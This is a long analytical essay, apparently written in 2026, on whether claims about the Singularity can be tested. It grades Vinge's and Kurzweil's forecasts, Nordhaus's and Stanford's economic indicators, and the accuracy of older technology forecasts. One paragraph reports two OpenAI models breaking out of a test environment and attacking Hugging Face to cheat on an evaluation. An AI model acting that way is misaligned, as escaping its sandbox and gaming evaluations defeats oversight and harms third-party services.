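Eden (2016) concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of the Singularity share three elements: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Clark's forecast is mainly about acceleration. Musk's reason was that AI is "already superhuman at many things", which is only part of superintelligence and has been true of computers for decades. Altman left out discontinuity on purpose. All three could be right about the events without describing what Vinge predicted.

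### The objection from Sydney

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, University of Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that Altman is wrong. They say the Singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that AI does neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and making it smarter takes another training run, which humans set up. They also deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which a machine could overtake a human, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do.

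Riemer and Peter's objection about self-improvement is testable, because it would no longer apply if an AI trained a better successor without human help and that successor did the same. But they ask for more than Good, who expected machines to design better machines. A machine can do that without changing itself. Axios used a standard closer to Good's, requiring AI to build its successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not met it.

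If, as their second objection holds, it makes no sense to ask whether machines are more intelligent than humans, then no observation could show whether the Singularity had arrived. Altman's claim would then be meaningless rather than wrong. They could avoid this problem by naming a list of tasks, since people can test whether a machine is better than humans at every one of them.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Commentators drew opposite conclusions from this without disputing what the models had done. Musk replied to a post about this and other advances by writing that we are in the Singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, disagreed because the models had not set their own goals or sustained themselves. Riemer and Peter saw only a security failure.

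| Version of the claim | Who holds it | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity has crossed an event horizon | Altman, June 2025 | Nothing, unless he says what follows from it |
| AI is on one smooth exponential curve | Altman, July 2026 | A long plateau or a sudden jump |
| AI is superhuman at many things | Musk | Humans beating it at nearly everything |
| Humanity is in the foothills | Hassabis | Nothing, unless he says how far away the summit is |
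| Science as a whole is about to speed up | Clark | Research productivity that keeps falling for years |
| Machines that improve themselves and exceed humans do not exist yet | Riemer and Peter | An AI that repeatedly builds better successors alone and beats people at an agreed list of tasks |

### Is it a kind of faith?

Some critics think believers in the Singularity avoid tests because their belief is religious. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the most careful version of this argument in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2013). They grouped the Singularity with the miracles of Christianity as weighty, unseen and far off in time. Either a sound argument from accepted premises or evidence from experience could justify belief in such an event. They found that believers in the Singularity had neither, and called them *fideists*, people who believe on faith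 alone. They did not conclude that the Singularity won't happen.

Bringsjord and his co-authors based their argument on the evidence available at the time, and there is more now. Kahn's 2025 article describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and tests each new version. Over 80 rounds, its score on a standard programming test rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model inside it never changed, so this falls well short of an intelligence explosion. But someone who cites this result is arguing from experience, and Bringsjord and his co-authors would have to show that the experience is irrelevant.

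In *Software Immortals* (2013), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, argued that the hope of surviving death as a computer program is a kind of supernatural belief in technological form, and that the fear of death helps to explain it. The hope is also hard to test. An emulation of a dead woman might sincerely report that she had survived, but an accurate copy would say this whether or not she had, so its testimony could not settle the question.

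Carrico calls the more extreme kinds of futurism "faith-based" and "quasi-theological". Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, makes a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the plans of Silicon Valley's leaders are an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks it appeals to them partly because it promises to overcome death and every other limit, and partly because it is good for business.

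Ihde accused transhumanists of worshipping idols of paradise and prediction. More replied that perfection and paradise are religious ideas, whereas transhumanists want continual improvement with no endpoint. He did admit that some believers in the Singularity may lean toward magical thinking, because they expect a greater intelligence to transform the world almost instantly.

More said that the aim of prediction was to prepare for several possible futures, and that forecasters should choose methods according to how uncertain they are. When the range of outcomes is unbounded, he thought they could only look for analogies and make plans that would survive surprises. This is sensible advice, but it makes the charge of unfalsifiability harder to answer, since a person who only prepares for possibilities hasn't predicted anything. More also defended Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts of particular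 trends, which he thought had turned out rather well, a judgment he could make only because those forecasts were testable.

Ihde had a similar difficulty. He cited a survey of 1,500 technological predictions from 1890 to 1940, fewer than a third of which had worked out. Those predictions were falsifiable, since somebody checked them and found most of them wrong.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Becker in a very hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He hardly discusses the comparison with religion, but insists that the possibility of superintelligence is an empirical question, and that we will one day know the answer unless we go extinct first. This is only half right, because building a superintelligence would show that it is possible, but as long as nobody has built one, people can always say that nobody has done it yet, as with Popper's Latin couplets. Showing that it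 is impossible would take a convincing argument from physics or mathematics.

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy while demanding strict regulation of the companies that pursue it. But people can do a lot of damage pursuing something impossible. Alchemists, for example, could poison themselves with mercury while trying to turn lead into gold.

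He makes his best point by quoting Becker himself, who warned in a 2018 essay that "demanding falsifiability or observability, without any sort of subtlety, will hold science back". Becker's example was the neutrino, a particle that Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 and physicists first detected in 1956. A critic who had demanded an immediate test would have rejected a correct idea. But Pauli had specified what the particle had to do, so physicists knew what to look for. Forecasters who ask for the same patience should be as specific.

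### What a motive can't settle

A claim can be testable even if people believe it for bad reasons. In 1998 the novelist David Brin wrote, perhaps half joking, that he thought a Singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The awfulness of the alternative isn't evidence for a Singularity, but anyone could have checked his forecast if he had added a date and a definition.

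Religious believers have made testable claims. In 1596 Johannes Kepler argued that God had spaced the planets according to the five regular solids, which left room for exactly six planets. The discovery of a seventh, Uranus, in 1781 contradicted this. In the United States, followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, and their prediction failed when the day passed without his return.

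Some of Miller's followers then decided that the date had been correct but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody on Earth could see it. Their faith and hopes were much the same as before, but they had replaced a testable claim with an untestable one. A critic has to compare the two claims to notice the change. Critics should make the same comparison when someone predicts a violent break in history and later announces that it has happened gently.

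Critics have motives too. Ćirković thinks Becker's real aim is political, and he may be right, but that has no bearing on whether Becker's objections are sound. Motives matter more in grading a forecast. Someone who hopes to live forever is a poor judge of whether a vague prediction of immortality has come true, and so is someone who strongly dislikes the billionaires funding the pursuit of it.

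## Which transhumanist claims can be tested, and how have they fared?

Transhumanists have made many forecasts that could have been proved wrong. Vinge gave a range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence and described what people would see if it wasn't coming. Kurzweil published well over a hundred predictions for 2009, which volunteers have since graded. Economists have worked out how a Singularity would affect national statistics, and some check for those effects every month. The charge of unfalsifiability does not apply to these claims, though several have fared poorly.

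### Vinge's range of dates

Vinge knew that AI forecasts had a poor reputation. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making them for thirty years. Anyone can go on promising something "within thirty years" forever, so Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, printed with the paper in Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), he still thought the range reasonable.

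The early limit held, although few people in 1993 would have expected it to fail. The late limit is four years away. Vinge gave no probability, so it is unclear how much a miss would count against him. He also named no test for the event itself. AI has solved mathematical problems that defeated the best humans but still fails at some things children can do, so two fair judges could disagree about whether he has already been proved right. His claim that progress would become much faster once greater minds were driving it is easier to check.

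In the abstract of the same paper, he wrote that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ran out in March 2023 with humans still in charge, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. "Shortly after" could mean almost anything, and people might have the means to build something without knowing it, so the range of years is a much better forecast.

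Vinge also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to achieve superhumanity than building AI. So far this looks wrong. He suggested entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and for some years such teams did beat the best programs, but a human partner now adds little or nothing. He could reply that his broad definition of amplification includes better access to information. By that definition, everyone who consults an AI is an example, which makes the claim much harder to refute.

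### The signs of failure

Vinge considered what people would see if the Singularity was not coming. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than was generally believed, which might leave the hardware of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep it growing.

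The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising quickly around 2005 because of heat, and manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. He thinks improvement in chips may have slowed in the last decade of that period, but that parallel computing and better software made up for it in many applications.

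Supercomputers are a useful check on what happened next. Their speed grew by 82 percent a year from 2007 to 2016, when the fastest performed 93 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, one would have reached 10^18 in about four years, or 2020. (Nordhaus wrote 2017, which seems to be a slip.) Frontier was the first to reach it officially, in 2022. Growth had slowed a little but had not come close to stopping.

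In a talk, Vinge (2005) listed further symptoms of failure, including the collapse of large software projects and hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law. Such projects have collapsed, including a national system for patient records that Britain's government dismantled in 2011 after spending billions of pounds. But Vinge had said in 1998 that some disasters of this kind would happen either way, so these collapses are weak evidence of failure.

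Demand is a clearer case. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five large technology companies made capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020. Their yearly total had passed $400 billion by 2025 and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be three doublings in six years. The total includes some things other than computers, but spending that doubles every two years matches the pace of Moore's law even without counting improvements in the chips.

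The most interesting of Vinge's warnings was half a joke. He called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law: the effectiveness E of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness H of the hardware. In symbols,

E = c log₂ H,

where c is a constant. If hardware doubles every year, then H = 2^t after t years, and E = ct. Software would improve by the same amount each year and never run away.

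Vinge had no way to measure effectiveness, but AI researchers have since found a similar pattern. On many tests, each tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same improvement. Vinge offered this pattern as a reason there might be no Singularity, but AI has improved enormously while following it. Equal gains on a test may differ greatly in practical value. For example, a student who improves from 40 to 60 percent in arithmetic still makes too many mistakes to do the accounts, while an improvement from 80 to 100 percent makes the student able to do them.

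### The signs of success

In 1998 Vinge suggested judging whether the Singularity was coming by how engineers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic methods, in which the same input always gives the same output under rules somebody wrote, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms.

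This was an excellent forecast. Today's AI systems are neural networks, loosely modeled on nerve cells. A training process adjusts billions of connections until the network performs well, without anyone writing its rules. When a network produces text, it usually picks each word partly at random. Vinge also expected people to accept such unpredictability even where lives were at stake, and neural networks now help control driverless taxis.

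His date was somewhat early. In 2013, when his fifteen years ended, the largest computers still mostly ran conventional programs, such as simulations of weather and nuclear weapons. By 2026 companies were building computing sites especially for neural networks, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates cost about $41 billion per gigawatt. The forecast could easily have failed, because in 1998 most programmers considered neural networks a minor technique.

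Vinge's other main sign, lasting technological unemployment rather than jobs moving between industries, has not appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on the labor market are small and somewhat mixed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the boom has lowered US unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, because data center construction and rising share prices have increased spending. Lasting technological unemployment could still come later, and Vinge gave no date for it.

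He also mentioned a less famous sign, that the most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists. Mathematics may be the first field to reach that point. In September the Fields medallists complained about a shortage of time to understand new proofs, not a lack of anyone to find them.

### How Kurzweil graded himself, and how others did

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total, a figure that Dan Luu, who scores futurists on his website, says other people often repeat.

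The predictions Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" were mostly late. For example, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 × 10^15 operations per second by 2009, but IBM was not due to switch one on until 2012. He argued that a few years hardly mattered because critics had expected such advances to take decades or centuries longer.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, thought that someone else should grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so he split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online. Nine of the eighteen people who signed up submitted assessments, making 531 judgments in total. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Armstrong published the results in 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil*.

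The instructions, which Armstrong reprinted in the second part of *Assessing Kurzweil*, were fairly generous about timing but strict about wording. Volunteers judged predictions against the world as it was in 2011, so a prediction could be two years late and still count. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected, and whether believing the prediction could have helped that reader. They could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. Trivial predictions counted as much as bold ones.

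A second group, working through a volunteering website called Youtopia, marked the same statements. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements.

| Year predicted | Grader | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% "partially correct" | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
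| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Lateness can't explain much of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers', because the volunteers had already allowed him two extra years. The way he counted might explain some of it. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that predictions often come in clusters, in which three depend on a fourth. A scorer may be tempted to count four successes if the cluster comes true but only one failure if it doesn't. If ten clusters of four came true and ten didn't, this method would give 40 successes and 10 failures, or 80 percent, for a forecaster who was right half the time. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil did this, but he found 25 fewer predictions in the book than Armstrong did.

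The volunteers may have been too harsh. Some probably marked a product as nonexistent because they had never heard of it, whereas Kurzweil knew the market for odd gadgets very well. The two groups' scores also differ by 12 percentage points, although the Youtopia group covered all but one of the same statements, so a forecaster's score depends a good deal on who marks it. Even so, both groups put Kurzweil below 50 percent. Armstrong's description of him as an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment seems about right.

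### One prediction, two verdicts

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 most portable computers would not have keyboards. A critic marked this false because almost every laptop had a keyboard. Kurzweil marked it correct because he also counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, and most of them had no keyboard.

His reading is reasonable, and the original passage mentions devices that make phone calls and give directions. But he defended the prediction by saying that when he wrote it, every portable computer had a keyboard. That is true only of laptops, since many portable devices in the 1990s, including electronic organizers and digital watches, had a processor and no keyboard. The prediction was false in 2009 if "portable computer" means a laptop, and it may well have been true before he made it if the term means any portable device with a processor. It is an impressive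 success only if the term's meaning changes from laptops in 1999 to other portable devices in 2009.

Rennie found the same problem in Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would disappear by 2010. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, they had already disappeared by Kurzweil's loose definition when he made the claim on stage, because many people in the audience probably had a smartphone or organizer in their pockets.

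Vague quantities make predictions hard to grade even when the graders have no record to defend. Volunteers in the 2020 exercise disagreed most about the prediction that computation would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. The standard deviation of their marks was 1.7, out of a possible maximum of 2. They presumably agreed on the facts about students but disagreed about what "rarely" means.

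### Early, or just wrong?

The volunteers agreed perfectly on five of the 2019 predictions, all about virtual reality and remote contact, and marked them false. They included predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye and that people would have access to fully convincing artificial touch. The prediction with the best marks was that the human underclass would still be an issue. A close second, which is much more impressive, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

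Some of Kurzweil's admirers think he gets the events right and the dates wrong, which can be tested. If he is always ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029, and the Singularity, which he forecast in 2005 for 2045, should come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, most of the 2019 predictions should be true in 2039, and the Singularity should come in 2085. But one reader who analyzed the pattern of marks found no single factor that accounted for more than 14 percent of the variation, so a simple error of timing seems unlikely.

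### Where the dates 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by then, convincing human judges in conversation that it is human. In 2002 he bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules call for long interviews by several judges, so a machine can't pass by evading questions for five minutes.

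Machines can already pass a short Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told one model to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's date looked eccentric when he chose it, but he now seems more likely than not to win his bet. He has said that if a machine passes in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his vision will still be essentially correct. That is a fair way to judge the prediction in hindsight, but it would be better if he said in advance how long a delay would show that his vision was wrong.

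The date 2045 comes from a calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by then. A trillion dollars spent on computers that year would buy a billion times as much, or 10^35. Ten billion human brains, at 10^16 calculations per second each, perform 10^26 in total, so the new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity.

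Buyers are ahead of schedule on the spending, which Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put close to a trillion dollars already. They are behind on the price. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2025 could perform about 10^15 calculations per second, counting very imprecise ones. If the cost keeps falling by 53 percent a year, $1,000 will buy about

10^15 / 0.47^20 ≈ 3.6 × 10^21

calculations per second in 2045. This is some 28,000 times too few, and the trend wouldn't reach 10^26 until about 2059. Kurzweil expects the trend itself to speed up, which may rescue him. But even at the slower rate, a trillion dollars would buy about 36,000 times the capacity of all human brains. If his argument from capacity is sound at all, it hardly matters that he missed the number.

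### Better on software than on bodies

Kurzweil's record is much easier to understand if AI and biology are considered separately. He predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Machine translation and live captions of speech also arrived, though later than he predicted. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, while his predictions about software were generally much better. As an example of a hardware miss, the commenter cited carbon nanotube chips, which were supposed to be common by 2019.

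The claims about bodies have done worst. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was 78.8 that year. It rose from 78.7 in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024, or about a week a year on average, despite a sharp fall during the Covid pandemic. Kurzweil now expects people who take good care of themselves to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, the point at which medicine adds more than a year to their remaining lives every year.

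He also expected robots the size of blood cells to be working inside the brain by about 2030. In 2018 researchers in China and the United States folded strands of DNA into tiny tubes, which opened inside tumors in mice and released a drug that cut off the blood supply. Opening once is a much simpler task than reading neurons and sending radio messages, as his robots would have to do. Brain implants have advanced further. In January 2024 the company Neuralink gave a paralyzed man an implant with 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The man could soon move a cursor by thinking.

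Kurzweil expected faster progress in medicine because he thought biology had just become an information technology, the only kind of technology his law of accelerating returns covers. His evidence was that the cost of reading DNA was halving every year. He was right about DNA, since the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000 twenty years later. But people didn't live much longer as a result. Curing an old person of heart disease apparently isn't an information technology yet. Although his life expectancy forecast was wrong, Kurzweil can reply that the cures will follow once AI designs them, and that the deadlines for nanorobots and escape velocity haven't passed.

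### What would an economic singularity look like?

Kurzweil's forecasts also imply that income growth should speed up. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that, on his account, technical improvement speeds up over time and raises productivity, which raises incomes.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests in a paper first released in 2015, revised in 2017 and published in a journal in 2021. He defines the *Singularity* more narrowly than Vinge did, as a time when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year.

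Cheap computers alone don't produce such growth, because electronic output can't replace goods such as food. Growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is greater than 1, a fall in computer prices leads firms to buy so many more computers that computers' share of costs rises. If it is less than 1, that share falls, and the inputs that computers can't replace limit growth. In Nordhaus's example, replacing one of two pilots doubles the output per pilot, but replacing both removes the need for pilots.

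In his model, the economy's growth rate is

g = a(h + k) + (1 − a)n.

Here h is the yearly improvement in information capital (computers, software and the like), k is the growth in its quantity, n is the growth of the labor force, and a is the share of output that goes to information capital. If h is 10 percent, k is 3 percent and n is zero, the economy grows by 2.6 percent a year when a is 0.2 and by 10.4 percent when a is 0.8. A richer economy builds more information capital, so k rises, and growth has no upper limit.

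Nordhaus ran the model with an elasticity of 1.25. Growth was unremarkable for decades, then became extremely fast after about 70 years. Surprisingly, wages also rose very fast, because the economy grew enormous even as workers' share of it became tiny.

He also considered whether consumers could cause a Singularity by spending a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. They couldn't, even in theory, and in practice they spend slightly less on such products as prices fall.

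The tests below check American data for signs of this process. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates them, keeping three of Nordhaus's six tests and adding others for a total of 12 indicators.

| What a Singularity requires | Nordhaus's result, 2017 | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
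| Productivity grows faster and faster | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Passed, but far from the threshold until about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped, since it could move either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, but more than 100 years away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
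| Official figures miss a lot of productivity growth | Failed | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. According to Futurism, two of the seven indicators in the 2015 version were positive, so the revision changed little.

### The figures for 2026

Two of Stanford's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation in July 2026, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab found no decisive evidence overall. Output and productivity were growing at about their usual rates.

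The two strong results are less impressive than they sound. The lab estimates where each indicator stood in 2010 and simulates how far it would normally move from that level. A value in the top 5 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, so an indicator that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising will pass. The lab describes both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in total assets this way. It chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but Nordhaus found much the same trends in 2017, before the current AI systems existed.

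Furman's estimates suggest the same. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he found that the data center boom had raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, mostly because the equipment is imported. Including the effect of higher share prices raises the figure to 0.6 percent, which an economy growing by 2 percent a year adds in less than four months. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model and measure extra spending, whereas Nordhaus's Singularity depends on what the economy can produce. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

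Stephen Brown of the firm Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity growth because the information and communication industries had produced more while employing fewer people. He may be right about those industries, but they would have to become a far larger part of the economy to pass Nordhaus's test.

Negative results are also weaker evidence about the future than Nordhaus's dates suggest. The tests are good at showing that an economic Singularity hasn't started, but rather poor at showing that one won't start soon. Nordhaus calculated his dates by assuming that the two positive trends would continue in a straight line until they reached the level at which his model takes off, whereas the idea of a Singularity is that trends will depart from their past course. In his own simulation, someone who applied the tests in the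 early decades would have concluded that nothing was about to happen.

### Kelly's chart and Modis's milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events getting shorter toward the present.

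Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that such a chart points to the present no matter when somebody draws it. A scholar in 1700 could list great events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years before. Each gap between events would be a tenth of the previous one, so the points would fall on a straight line, and the scholar would conclude that history was about to reach its climax. People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so their lists tend to look like this in any century.

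This objection to the chart is serious, because the chart would have pointed to the reader's own time at any date. It doesn't affect the curve for the price of computing, because those measurements don't depend on who looks at them. The chart can still be tested if someone keeps its list of events unchanged and waits to see whether new events occur when it predicts.

Theodore Modis, who expects progress to follow an S-curve, published his own list of milestones in 2002 and fitted curves to it. About twenty years later, he reported that exponential progress should have produced five more milestones since then as important as nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA or the internet. He counted none. If milestones arrived at random, with an average of five in that period, the chance of seeing none would be e^−5, or about 0.7 percent.

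The test's weakness is that Modis, who has a rival theory, did the counting. People also tend to recognize milestones late. Few in 1950 would have put the transistor on a list with nuclear energy. Since his article appeared, AI has become a strong candidate. Even if we count it within the same period, the exponential version of the chart gives only about a 4 percent chance of seeing no more than one milestone. That version is therefore doubtful, unless several other milestones have gone unnoticed.

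### Does success with computers support claims about posthumans?

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware will not level off in the early 2000s if the Singularity is coming (Vinge) | Tested: it didn't level off |
| The largest systems will use biology-like methods (Vinge) | Tested: right, though somewhat late |
| Predictions for 2009 and 2019 (Kurzweil) | Tested: mixed for 2009, mostly false for 2019 |
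| Life expectancy over 100 by 2019 (Kurzweil) | Tested: false |
| A machine passes a long Turing test by 2029 (Kurzweil) | Testable by 2029, and going well |
| Greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 (Vinge) | Testable by 2030, if people agree on a definition |
| Nanorobots in the brain and escape velocity by about 2030 (Kurzweil) | Testable soon, and going badly |
| A billionfold increase over human computing capacity by 2045 (Kurzweil) | Testable in 2045, and behind schedule |
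| Most emulated workers are copies of fewer than a thousand people (Hanson) | No test unless emulation works |
| Former humans trade memories until nobody owns them (Moravec) | No test, since it has no date |
| What any of this feels like | No agreed test at all |

The transhumanist claims that people have tested are mostly about dates and machines, while those without a test are mostly about posthuman beings. Evidence for the first group gives only a little support to the second, because posthuman minds of the kind Moravec described would need very powerful computers, and those are arriving.

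The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose someone gave Moravec's scenario a 10 percent chance, and thought computers certain to become powerful enough if the scenario was true and 70 percent likely to do so anyway. After the computers arrive, the chance rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.137,

or about 14 percent. Good evidence for cheap computing is weak evidence for shared memories, because cheap computing was likely with or without them.

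A forecaster's past accuracy might be some evidence for their later predictions. Kurzweil's record is a reason for caution, since he was right about the cost of reading DNA but badly wrong about how long people would live. Claims that posthumans will rebuild their bodies rely on the same inference as his lifespan forecasts, from progress in handling biological information to progress in changing the body.

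Claims about the structure of artificial minds are easier to test, because people have started to build things that resemble them. Vinge expected minds that copy themselves and merge. AI companies already run many thousands of copies of one model at once, and in 2022 researchers showed that averaging the weights of several versions of a network can produce one that outperforms each of them. The method works only when the versions started from the same trained network, so it doesn't show that minds with different origins could merge.

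## How accurate are technology forecasts made decades ahead?

Vinge and Kurzweil are two forecasters among thousands, and people still read them partly because some of their predictions came true. Grading a large set of old forecasts, including forgotten ones, is a better test of forecasting accuracy. Researchers have tried this several times since the 1970s.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

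In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in science and industry independently grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 for something that hadn't happened yet but might. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

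About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave the best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave the worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright also divided the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, but fewer than half were accurate in every other field.

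The economist John Kay (1998) had noticed the same split in *The future is not what it used to be*. He points out that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have expected far more than actually happened in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Some of the failures had nothing to do with engineering. For example, automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them.

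Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018, when they graded forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects. Kurzweil's forecasts, which have been more accurate about software than about bodies, therefore follow a common pattern. Whole brain emulation would depend on both information technology and physical technology, because someone must slice and scan a real brain before a computer can run the copy.

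A score of 45 percent is much lower than Kahn and Wiener expected, though it is hard to say whether it is good. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checks this against a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations that Kahn and Wiener rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, so Kahn and Wiener must have given the innovations on the main list more than 83 percent. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is difficult to reconcile with a list of 100 very likely inventions.

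*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is older and covers a longer period. It compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. This seems to be the survey that Ihde cited against transhumanists, and his lower figure presumably leaves out the predictions that were still on the way. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

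Wise also found that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for *The Age of Em*, which is almost entirely about effects. A technology's effects depend on what people do with it. The effects of the car, for example, depended on where people chose to live once they had one.

### Why most old forecasts can't be graded

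Luke Muehlhauser investigated long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and hoped to find many more studies like these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned very little, mainly because of how people had made and recorded the forecasts.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether Deep Blue was one. Others were precise, but there were no reliable figures to check them against. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

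Even a precise forecast can be right or wrong depending on how it is interpreted. In 1977, one forecaster predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. This was right for new cars, which averaged about 28 in 2000, but too high for all cars on the road, which averaged about 22.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 percent sure. Their forecasts usually had no *baseline* either, a simple rival method that shows how hard the questions were. Without one, a forecaster can have a perfect record just by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organizations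 behind the best-known long-range studies never went back to check the forecasts.

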